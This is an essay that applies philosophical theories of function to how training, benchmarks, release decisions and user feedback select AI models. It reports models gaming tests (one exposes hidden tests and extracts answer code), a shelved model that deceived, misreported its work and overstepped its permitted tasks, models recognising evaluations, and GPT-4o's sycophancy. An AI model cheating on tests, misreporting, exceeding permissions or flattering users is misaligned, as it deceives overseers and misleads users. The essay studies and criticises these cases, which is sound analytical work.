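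The philosopher Peter Schulte suggested that the rocks aren't competing. When a fast mouse gets to a food pellet before a slow mouse does, she benefits from the same act that harms him. A hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one, and wears itself away too. Garson accepts much of this but finds Schulte's account of competition too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking benefits from an act that harms other animals, but it isn't competing with them. He thinks competitors must be using up something they both need. Animals can also help one another get it, for instance by driving a different species away from the pool. He therefore redefines a population as a collection of individuals of the same type that, by using common resources, affect one another's ability to use those resources, and so affect one another's chances of surviving, lasting or reproducing.

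Garson doesn't apply his definition of a population to AI models, but two competing assistants fit it fairly well, since an hour or a subscription that someone gives to one isn't available to the other. An old and a new model from the same company share customers and computer chips while both are in service. If the company retires the old one before the new one starts, they share nothing and aren't a population. Unreleased candidates are harder to classify because they compete for almost nothing except the one place in the product, and it isn't clear that a place is a resource. But picking one candidate out of five is a clear case of selection, and if Garson's definition leaves it out, the definition is too narrow for artifacts.

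The table applies the three theories to four invented habits.

| Habit | Strong theories that require copying | Buller's weak theory | Garson's generalized theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| It kept a series going, but no rival ever lacked it | No function | Function | No function |
| Developers copied it because models without it lost users | Function | Function | Function |
| It kept a model in service longer than its rivals, but nobody copied the model | No function | No function | Function |
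| It spread only because it came along with a useful habit | No function | No function | No function |

Dropping the requirement of copying therefore matters most for a model that stays popular but has no descendants.

### Is training a kind of selection?

Much of what a model does comes from its training, which usually works on one model at a time. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, adjusts the model's weights little by little to reduce its errors, rather than producing many variants and keeping the best.

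Post-training with rewards looks more like selection because it favours some answers over others, but there is still only one model.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, thinks that learning resembles natural selection closely enough to produce functions. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who allows both selection and learning from feedback as sources of function. Selection acts on a population and learning acts on a single system, but Butlin finds the same elements in both:

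- a population or system with features that can persist or change;
- an environment;
- inputs from the environment;
- outputs that affect the environment;
- feedback that determines which features persist.

Natural selection makes traits more or less common among organisms, while learning preserves or modifies features of a single system, such as combinations of weights. In both cases, Butlin says, the function of a feature that persists is to produce the effect that caused it to persist. For example, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training it would have developed some pattern of activity that occurs when a picture shows a panda and leads to the label "panda". Training preserved the connections behind this pattern because they led to correct labels, so on Butlin's account their function is to produce correct labels.

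This account suits gradient descent better than the potter comparison suggests. The connections behind the panda pattern develop gradually. A weak version slightly reduces the error, so the algorithm strengthens those connections, which reduces the error further. The final connections exist partly because of what earlier versions did.

Garson's theory also requires rivals, and there may be some inside the network. Suppose two patterns could each lead to the right label, one responding to black eye patches and the other to bamboo. Once the network relies on eye patches and makes few errors, the algorithm has little left to correct, so it does little to strengthen the response to bamboo. The remaining error is then somewhat like a limited resource that both patterns draw on. The comparison is loose, because patterns in a network share weights and lack the clear boundaries that neurons have.

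Millikan's theory offers another way for training to produce functions, whether or not training counts as selection. Garson reports Brandon Conley's suggestion that connections in the brain can get derived proper functions from the mechanism that shapes them. Engineers have copied training algorithms for decades because earlier ones produced networks that did their tasks well. If producing such networks is the algorithms' direct function, the connections they produce get derived functions, just as a chameleon's new shade of brown does.

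### Functions and goals

Butlin distinguishes having functions from having goals. A heart has a function but no goals, and he thinks the same is true of AlexNet because it learned only which label was right for each picture, and its answer to one picture didn't affect which picture came next. This is supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward, and each output affects the inputs that follow.

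Butlin's example of reinforcement learning is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. A move may earn no points and still be necessary for reaching a place where points are available. DQN therefore keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow from each move. After a move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

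R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the current estimate for move a in situation s, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best move in the next situation. The number γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose DQN's estimate for a move is 2, the move brings no immediate reward, the estimate for the best next move is 10, and γ is 0.9. The error is then 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so DQN raises its estimate for the first move. Over many games, the estimate for a move comes to reflect the points that the move eventually leads to.

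Butlin holds that a system has goals, and so is an agent in a minimal sense, if it has learned to produce outputs because of how they contribute to reward over a whole series of interactions. It keeps its goals even if its developers stop the learning, because its outputs still result from what it learned earlier. A language model that has learned only to predict the next word has no goals in this sense, because its predictions did not affect the text it saw next during training. He notes that developers sometimes train such models further by reinforcement learning.

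For a chatbot, the effects that training selects for seem to depend on what the reward covers. If raters score single replies, training can favour praise because raters like it, but not because it makes users write back. If the reward covers whole conversations, training can favour praise for both reasons, and on Butlin's account the model could then have the goal of keeping the conversation going. Praise can have a function in either case, because a function requires much less than a goal.

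### What the inner states of a model are for

Other philosophers have used training to argue that a model's inner states can be about the world. In 1990, Stevan Harnad posed the problem they address by imagining someone who tries to learn Chinese only from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters leads only to more characters. A model that has learned only from text seems to be in the same position, with long lists of numbers in place of the characters.

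Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models escape this position. The paper's final version (2026) sets two conditions for an inner state to be about something in the world. The state must stand in an appropriate causal relation to that thing and carry information about it, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare such states to cells in the visual part of the brain, which have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for doing so. A cell that responds when there is no edge counts as making an error only because it has this function.

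Text can supply the causal relation, since the people who wrote it had seen dogs and rain. For the history of selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training. When developers adjust a chatbot to give accurate answers, some inner states persist because the information they carry makes the answers accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière are less confident that learning to predict text is enough alone, but they think it may be in narrow domains. A network that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the position on the board, because tracking it improves the predictions. Researchers have found such states in these networks and shown that they affect the output. This doesn't imply that the models understand anything or have minds, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that they do.

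Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects their conclusion. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article came out in 2026.) He grants that there is "genuine selection" in training and asks what it selects for. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so flies themselves helped to shape the frog's eye. Training a language model selects for text that suits what comes next or pleases a rater. A rater who knows about fire may score a sentence about it, but the model receives only the score. On Cojocariu's view, the model's only connection with the world is borrowed from the raters.

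He illustrates this with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their use of words such as "outside" and "heavy" soon changes, because going outside can kill them and everything weighs less. The model keeps recommending that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

This example doesn't show that the model's states lack functions. A frog moved to a pond full of floating seeds will snap at them, but its eye still has the function of detecting flies. On Millikan's theory, things often fail to perform their functions when conditions differ from those in which their ancestors succeeded. It also matters little that someone else sets the standard. Pointers got their skill because owners bred from the dogs that pointed well, and the skill still concerns birds. But pointers encounter birds directly, whereas the model encounters only text, so this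 comparison answers only part of the objection. The objection also applies less to training in which a computer runs the model's code and rewards the model if the tests pass, because no rater judges the result.

Sober's distinction helps to answer Cojocariu's question about what training selects for. If raters look up the capital of Peru and reward the right answer, they reward it partly because it is true, so training selects for truth as well as approval. If they can't tell a true claim about a rare disease from a plausible false one, truth makes no difference to the reward, and training selects only for plausibility. A model's internal states may therefore have the function of tracking the facts on one subject but only of producing convincing sentences on another. To find out which function they have on a given subject, we would need to know what the raters checked.

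### Parts and products

A state that tracks a chessboard has a function within the model, but that doesn't make the model a product for playing chess. Likewise, hearts are for pumping blood, but it doesn't follow that animals are. Conversely, a company may sell a model for drafting letters even though most of the model's inner states came from predicting text unrelated to letters.

The two kinds of function explain different things. Garson holds that natural selection explains why stripes are common among zebras, but not why a particular zebra has them, which depends on its genes and development. Not everyone agrees with him about zebras, but the distinction works well for AI models. If people prefer agreeable models, that can explain why most models in use are agreeable. Why a particular model is agreeable depends on its training and on what its developers took from earlier models.

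The same habit can therefore have one function because of training and another because of what happened to the finished model. Garson accepts that such functions can conflict. The brain's reward system evolved to make people pursue things such as food, but learning can give it the function of making them pursue cocaine instead. Suppose raters rewarded a model for opening its comments on a draft with an accurate verdict. Training produced several versions, and the company released and later copied the one whose opening remarks brought the most users back. Those remarks happened to be the kindest. When that model's successor calls a poor draft promising, its opening remark fails to perform the function it got from the raters but performs the one it got from the release.

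## Selection by tests and release decisions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) points out that the candidates for a release usually perform about equally well overall but excel at different tasks, because their post-training differed. Developers have to compromise across many tests when they pick the official version, and a clear lead on one prominent ranking can decide the choice.

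Suppose a developer has five candidate models, A to E. It scores them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, asks people to compare their replies, and checks whether they help with crimes or exceed their instructions. C does best, so the developer releases it and shelves the others. C now has far more copies than its rivals, but these copies are identical and will disappear when the service ends. C's effect on the lineage depends on what the developer reuses from it in the next model.

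All five candidates probably learned from the same text with the same software, and the next model would inherit these whichever candidate won. Choosing C therefore affects only what set C apart, perhaps a reward for short answers during training. If the developer uses that reward again because C did well with it, selection has spread the reward. If a new team devises its own rewards, the developer has released C without passing on its reward. A test score contributes to selection only if someone acts on it, however widely people quote it.

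### Private contests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site assigns each model i a strength π_i and assumes that i beats j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). It finds the strengths that best fit the votes and converts them into scores.

Singh and colleagues studied about two million of these contests, involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in early 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google in the same period.

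Publishing the best of many scores helps a company even if all its versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on who happens to vote. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error range from 18 to 29 points, so even the larger gap may be partly luck. How much a company could gain from many entries is less clear, because the paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

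On Millikan's theory, a lucky win can't give a feature a function. If a company released the copy that scored 1069 and dropped the other, identical copy, no feature of the model would explain the choice.

Singh and colleagues didn't have the scores of Meta's 27 versions, so their count shows that Meta could have chosen its release by those scores, but not that it did. They also point out that the version on the public leaderboard may not be the one customers get. If it isn't, a version can score best without being copied.

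Another of their experiments shows that a model can improve at Arena contests without improving on a general exam. They fine-tuned the same base model three times, taking 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples from Arena contests. A language model then judged each version's answers to 500 Arena questions against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The share of wins rose from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the three versions scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent. A developer's choice of test would therefore have affected which version looked best. The Arena gain may still reflect a real improvement, since a model can become more useful to Arena's visitors in ways that an exam doesn't measure.

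### Coding tests with faults

Benchmarks that a computer marks may seem safer, because they don't depend on anyone's taste. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real open-source software. The model gets the code and a description of a fault, which it has to fix. A computer then runs tests the model hasn't seen, to check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

OpenAI published this set in August 2024, after engineers had screened 1,699 problems for it. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. Many of the tests required details that the description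 left out. In one case, a correct repair fails unless it includes a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description.

The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official fix, or exact wording from the problem, for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, its written reasoning used the software's release notes, which included a requirement missing from the problem description. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

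The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that an automated review had found 200 broken tasks and human engineers had found 249, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some tests again failed correct repairs. Others checked too little, so incomplete repairs could pass, and the engineers put 9.4 percent of all the tasks in that group.

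A company that chose between candidate models by their scores on these tests would therefore sometimes have rewarded memorized answers or penalized correct fixes. The audits don't show whether any company picked a candidate because of a faulty test.

### The many scores of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also pass a test by breaking the rules. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a person. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

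METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depends heavily on how it scores such attempts.

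| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and adds that the wording of its instructions may affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

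METR was measuring one model, not choosing among several. But suppose a developer had to choose between GPT-5.6 Sol and an honest model with a time horizon of 20 hours. The developer would pick the honest model if it counted cheating as failure, and GPT-5.6 Sol if it didn't notice the cheating. In the second case, the habit of cheating would have helped get GPT-5.6 Sol released. If later models inherited the habit, the habit would, on Millikan's theory, have the function of passing tests.

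### A model that OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

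The model had improved in other ways. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said that it was less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may be more likely to take unauthorised actions. If so, a developer that selects for persistence will tend to get such actions as a by-product, unless it also checks for them.

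OpenAI soon released related models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol came out at the company's developer conference, which began the day after the news about Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as OpenAI's new frontier model for the hardest projects, and Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor. By OpenAI's figures, the new model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

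OpenAI selected against GPT-6.1 Astra as a product when it shelved the model, but may still have used it to develop a successor. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra took weights, data or methods from it, and the numbering is poor evidence either way. Jain's comments are compatible with such reuse. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* relays from CNBC her statement that safety matters inside the company too, but that the bar is "extremely high" for models that go to users. A model that fails to meet that bar can still write training examples for its successor.

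Rejecting a model for overstepping also doesn't automatically give other models the function of staying within bounds. They would need an ancestor that OpenAI built on because it stayed within bounds, and GPT-6 Astra may be one. OpenAI built a new test after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. If OpenAI built on GPT-6 Astra partly because of this restraint, and later models inherited it, then keeping the model within its permissions is a function of the restraint. An intentionalist would agree, because OpenAI also wanted that result.

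A perfect score on such a test could also mean that the model recognises tests. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the environment METR was evaluating it in. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should also consider its findings on models' awareness of being tested. A model that behaves well only in tests gets the same score as one that behaves well generally, so if OpenAI keeps models for that score, it isn't obvious which kind it is selecting for.

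### Flies or small dark things

Philosophers have argued about a similar case for decades. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. Enough of these were flies to keep its ancestors alive, but a frog will also snap at a lead pellet. If the snap is for catching flies, a frog that swallows a pellet has failed, but if it is for catching small dark things, the frog has succeeded. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which of these the snap is for, because where the small dark things are flies, snapping at one is snapping at the other.

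The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fred Dretske's version, about ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets line up with magnetic north, which steers the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. In that case, the bacteria's magnets have either failed to indicate where oxygen is scarce or correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field.

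The corresponding question for coding models is whether developers kept a model because it repaired code or because it passed tests. Models usually passed the tests by repairing the code, so their history seems to fit both descriptions.

Millikan takes the frog's signal to represent flies. She looks at the systems in the animal that use a signal and asks what had to be true for them to do their job in the past. The frog's stomach benefited from a snap only when the snap brought in food. It gained nothing from some of the food being dark and moving, and pellets did not feed the frog.

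Her approach gives a less comforting answer for AI models. A pellet can't feed a frog, whereas a model that cheats on a test can still be released for passing it. If the release team looks only at the score, earlier models were released because they scored high, whether or not their repairs worked. The reasoning that picks out flies for the frog therefore picks out passing the test for the model. The answer changes if later selection depends on the repairs themselves. For example, if customers leave when the code doesn't work, and the developer builds only on models that keep customers, working repairs are also part of the reason the lineage continued.

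Karen Neander holds that a part's function is what the part itself contributes most directly, and that other parts are responsible for the rest. On her view, the frog's visual system has the function of detecting small, dark, moving things, because that is how it contributes to feeding. A frog that snaps at a pellet has nothing wrong with its eyes or brain, so a biologist would have no malfunction to look for.

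Neander's approach also gives a different result for a coding model, because the model repairs the code before the code passes the tests. The model changes the code, a computer runs the tests, and people compare the scores. The model's skill at repairing code most directly contributes a repair, so repairing code is that skill's function. A habit of digging out hidden tests most directly contributes the contents of those tests, and if this helped to get earlier models released, digging them out is that habit's function. Neander's approach therefore gives different functions to different traits of the same model, which seems right given that METR found some passes honest and others not.

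Both philosophers were writing about animals, and their answers conflict less when applied to models. A skill at repairing code can have the immediate function of repairing code and the more remote function of passing tests. If a model repairs the fault but fails the tests because its code doesn't use the name "get_annotation", the skill has performed only its immediate function. A habit of cheating does not have the function of repairing code, because it never repaired any.

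Dretske suggested another answer. An animal that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing represents the thing itself, because no fixed list of cues covers all the ways it might learn. Similarly, if a developer replaces each broken test with a new test of coding ability, its models might be for coding rather than for passing any particular test. Barry Loewer objected that an animal stops learning when it dies, which completes the list of cues. A developer likewise uses a finite number of tests, and "passing one of these" fits the history of its models as well as "repairing code" does. A defender can reply that only coding ability explains why the developer used these tests. This is a good reply, but it relies on what the developer was trying to measure, so it brings back the intentions that Preston wanted to do without.

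### When a test turns out to be broken

A developer's response to a broken test is some evidence of what the developer was selecting for. A developer that cared only about passing would have no reason to give up a test its models pass. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified although its own models had benefited from seeing the answers, and it withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro when the best models were passing four fifths of the tasks. Evaluators also revise their tests. In January, METR (2026) removed 15 tasks from its set, changed 53 and added 73.

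This evidence is weaker than it looks. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so the score no longer distinguished one company's model from another's very well, and OpenAI gave up little. The main part of that audit also started from problems that a model often failed, where auditors were more likely to find tests that rejected good work than tests that accepted bad work.

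A more serious difficulty is that the response shows what the developer wants, not why earlier models succeeded. The breeders in Griffiths's example would have stopped choosing long-tailed pigeons if they had learned that the tails didn't help, but the tails had already spread because the breeders thought they did. A developer might likewise be dismayed to learn that its last three models had memorised the answers, but if it picked them for their scores, that is still why they were selected.

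When developers stop selecting models by a test, the functions of later models can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Neander and Alex Rosenberg find a trait's function by tracing its lineage and dividing it wherever selection for some effect starts or stops. If developers stopped choosing models by SWE-bench Verified in 2026, passing it could be a function of earlier models' habits but not of the same habits in later ones. Applying this procedure requires knowing that they really stopped, and a company can stop publishing a score while its engineers still use it.

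The most useful evidence would come from decisions between a model that scored higher on a test and one that did the task better, for example by making better repairs. The release team's records could show whether it knew about the difference, which model it released, and which model's training methods it used again. The closest public case is the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI turned down a model that was in some ways more capable. But OpenAI knew about the overstepping because its tests had caught it, and a model that overstepped only when nobody was testing might have been released. METR has a similar worry about models in general: if future ones show far fewer bad tendencies, they may have learned to evade detection.

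Finding out whether a lineage has been selected for restraint or for passing tests of restraint would require looking at how its models behave in ordinary use, and whether that behavior affected which models the developer kept. Tests that a developer builds after training help a little, because they can't have shaped the model's weights. Passing them is therefore better evidence that the restraint extends beyond the situations used in training. But once the developer uses those tests to decide which models to release, passing them also helps keep a model in the lineage.

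## Selection by users and buyers: approval, flattery and return visits

Users can affect later models more directly than a benchmark does, because developers turn some of users' reactions into training rewards. When someone clicks the thumbs-up below an answer, the developer can use the click to make similar answers more likely. The user was judging one answer and may not know that the click affects others.

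Users also help developers choose between whole models. In an A/B test, the developer gives a candidate model to a small share of users, leaves everyone else with the current one, and compares the two groups. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. Any habit that pleases users can help a candidate do well in the test, even if nobody at the company has noticed the habit.

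Renewals and cancellations also affect how long a company keeps a model in service, but the buyer may not be the one who uses it. An office manager who buys an assistant for 500 employees may compare prices and security without ever reading one of its answers. If she renews because it is cheap, its pleasant manner didn't help keep it in service, even if her colleagues enjoyed it.

These kinds of feedback can favour different habits. A job applicant may give the model a thumbs-up for praising her covering letter, then cancel her subscription a month later because no employer has replied. A developer that trained on ratings would reward the praise, while one that kept whichever model had the fewest cancellations might end up with a model that praises less.

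### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best documented case of users' approval affecting a release is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the next year, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, combined them, and evaluated the result. Several reward signals in the training measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's written guidelines for how its models should behave.

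The fifth update, or one soon after it, added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably made sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

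Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh their doubts against the users' approval, and it released the update.

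The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday, OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company blamed itself for concentrating on short-term feedback and added that qualities it wanted, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects.

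This is close to the invented case of the manager who releases a flattering model because it gets more return visits. OpenAI's guidelines explicitly discourage sycophancy, so it is hard to argue that the company intended it. One important difference is that OpenAI reports that the trial users liked the new version, but not that they liked it for its flattery. They may have liked the fresher data or the better memory, in which case the flattery merely accompanied the features they liked, like the colour of the balls in Sober's toy.

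Suppose people in the trial preferred the new version to the old one because it flattered them. The copies that OpenAI ran that weekend would then exist partly because the same model's flattery had pleased people. This seems to satisfy Millikan's definition, so for a few days the flattery would have had the direct proper function of pleasing users. But it is a poor candidate for a lasting function, since OpenAI went back to a version without it and the withdrawn version probably left few or no descendants.

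Training could have given the flattery a function even if OpenAI had never released the update. On Butlin's account, if the thumbs-up rewards strengthened the habit of flattering users, the habit's function was to earn their approval.

### Users get GPT-4o back

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that OpenAI gave no notice and that old conversations with GPT-4o now opened in GPT-5 (Willison 2025).

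The launch of GPT-5 upset many users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, attributes the backlash to GPT-5's colder persona. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reports that some people cancelled their subscriptions.

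The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and said OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that the model had returned by the following Wednesday.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That share may understate how much people wanted the model, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, who had to select it from a menu. The retirement went ahead as planned. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model stayed available through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. Those companies may have kept using it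 for reasons unrelated to its warmth, such as the cost of adapting their software to a new model.

Users' approval therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months after its replacement arrived. On Garson's theory, which doesn't require copying, GPT-4o's warmth could have a function if it made the model last longer than its rivals. Whether it did is unclear, because GPT-4.1 and o4-mini left ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o.

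There is better evidence that the warmth was copied. OpenAI says feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company improved the newer models' personality and let users choose a tone, such as Friendly. If users had missed GPT-4o for its dry humour, OpenAI would presumably have aimed for dry humour instead. The later models' warmth therefore seems to depend on GPT-4o's in the way Millikan's definition requires, so pleasing users is probably a proper function of this warmth on both Millikan's and Preston's theories. An intentionalist can agree, because OpenAI knew what it was copying and why.

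A model can be warm without flattering its users, just as a warm doctor can still give a patient bad news. But some of the users who said they missed GPT-4o's warmth may really have missed being agreed with. If so, developers who set out to copy the warmth could have unintentionally copied some of the agreeableness too.

### Whether people come back for flattery

Before the trouble with GPT-4o, researchers suspected that ratings reward agreement. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and that they sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. These findings help explain how training on people's preferences could make a model agreeable, but they don't show that agreeable models keep more users.

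In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would come back to the AI (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*). In two of the experiments, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

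Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the experiment with real conflicts, and in one of those with imagined disputes, they also rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use the model again for similar questions. People who received flattering replies were 25 to 62 percent more convinced that they were in the right, depending on the experiment, and 10 to 28 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported two of these experiments in a preprint with the same title. In the experiment they added later, flattery affected people's judgement about equally whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

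These results are weaker evidence about return visits than they may seem. Participants said what they would do, but nobody checked whether they did it. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval, and few people enjoy being told they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. A user who avoids a model that condemns her might be just as happy with a friendly, fair model as with a flattering one.

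Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning and then decided, either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The researchers told some chatbots to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. This raised the share of supporting considerations in those chatbots' replies from 62 to 77 percent.

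Participants slightly disliked the extra flattery. On a five-point scale, they rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later decision, though this difference could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered more, as participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o.

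The two sets of results are compatible if people want some validation but no more than ordinary chatbots already give them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. It divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement (engaged validation of the user's perspective), and reports that people seem to welcome excitement but find obsequiousness off-putting.

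If this is right, selection by users would hold agreeableness near a certain level instead of pushing it ever higher. A plate's rim is similar, since a low rim lets the gravy run off and a very high one gets in the way of the fork. Once every potter makes rims of about the right height, slightly higher rims no longer sell better, but plates still have rims because they keep the gravy on. Likewise, the covariance in Price's equation could be close to zero among current models even if users' approval was keeping them agreeable.

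That remains a conjecture, because neither experiment included a chatbot that was as useful as the ordinary one but slightly less agreeable. The launch of GPT-5 came closer to this comparison, since users complained that it was colder than GPT-4o, but the two models also differed in many other ways.

### How agreeable current models are

Models remained agreeable after the withdrawal of the April update. Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard opening messages for their thirty decisions to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The imbalance was somewhat smaller in the earliest models, but it has shown no significant trend since 2024.

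Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models with twenty everyday choices, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow. The models could answer only yes or no. Parikh asked about both options in each pair so that a model's own preference would cancel out. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking if it was the better choice, models agreed 24 percentage points more often on average than when the user only asked. All but one of the models agreed more often.

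This doesn't mean they all flatter people. If a cat's owner has settled on a name, that is a good reason to think the name suits the cat. The choices also included a job offer and a decision to buy a house, where the same habit is more worrying.

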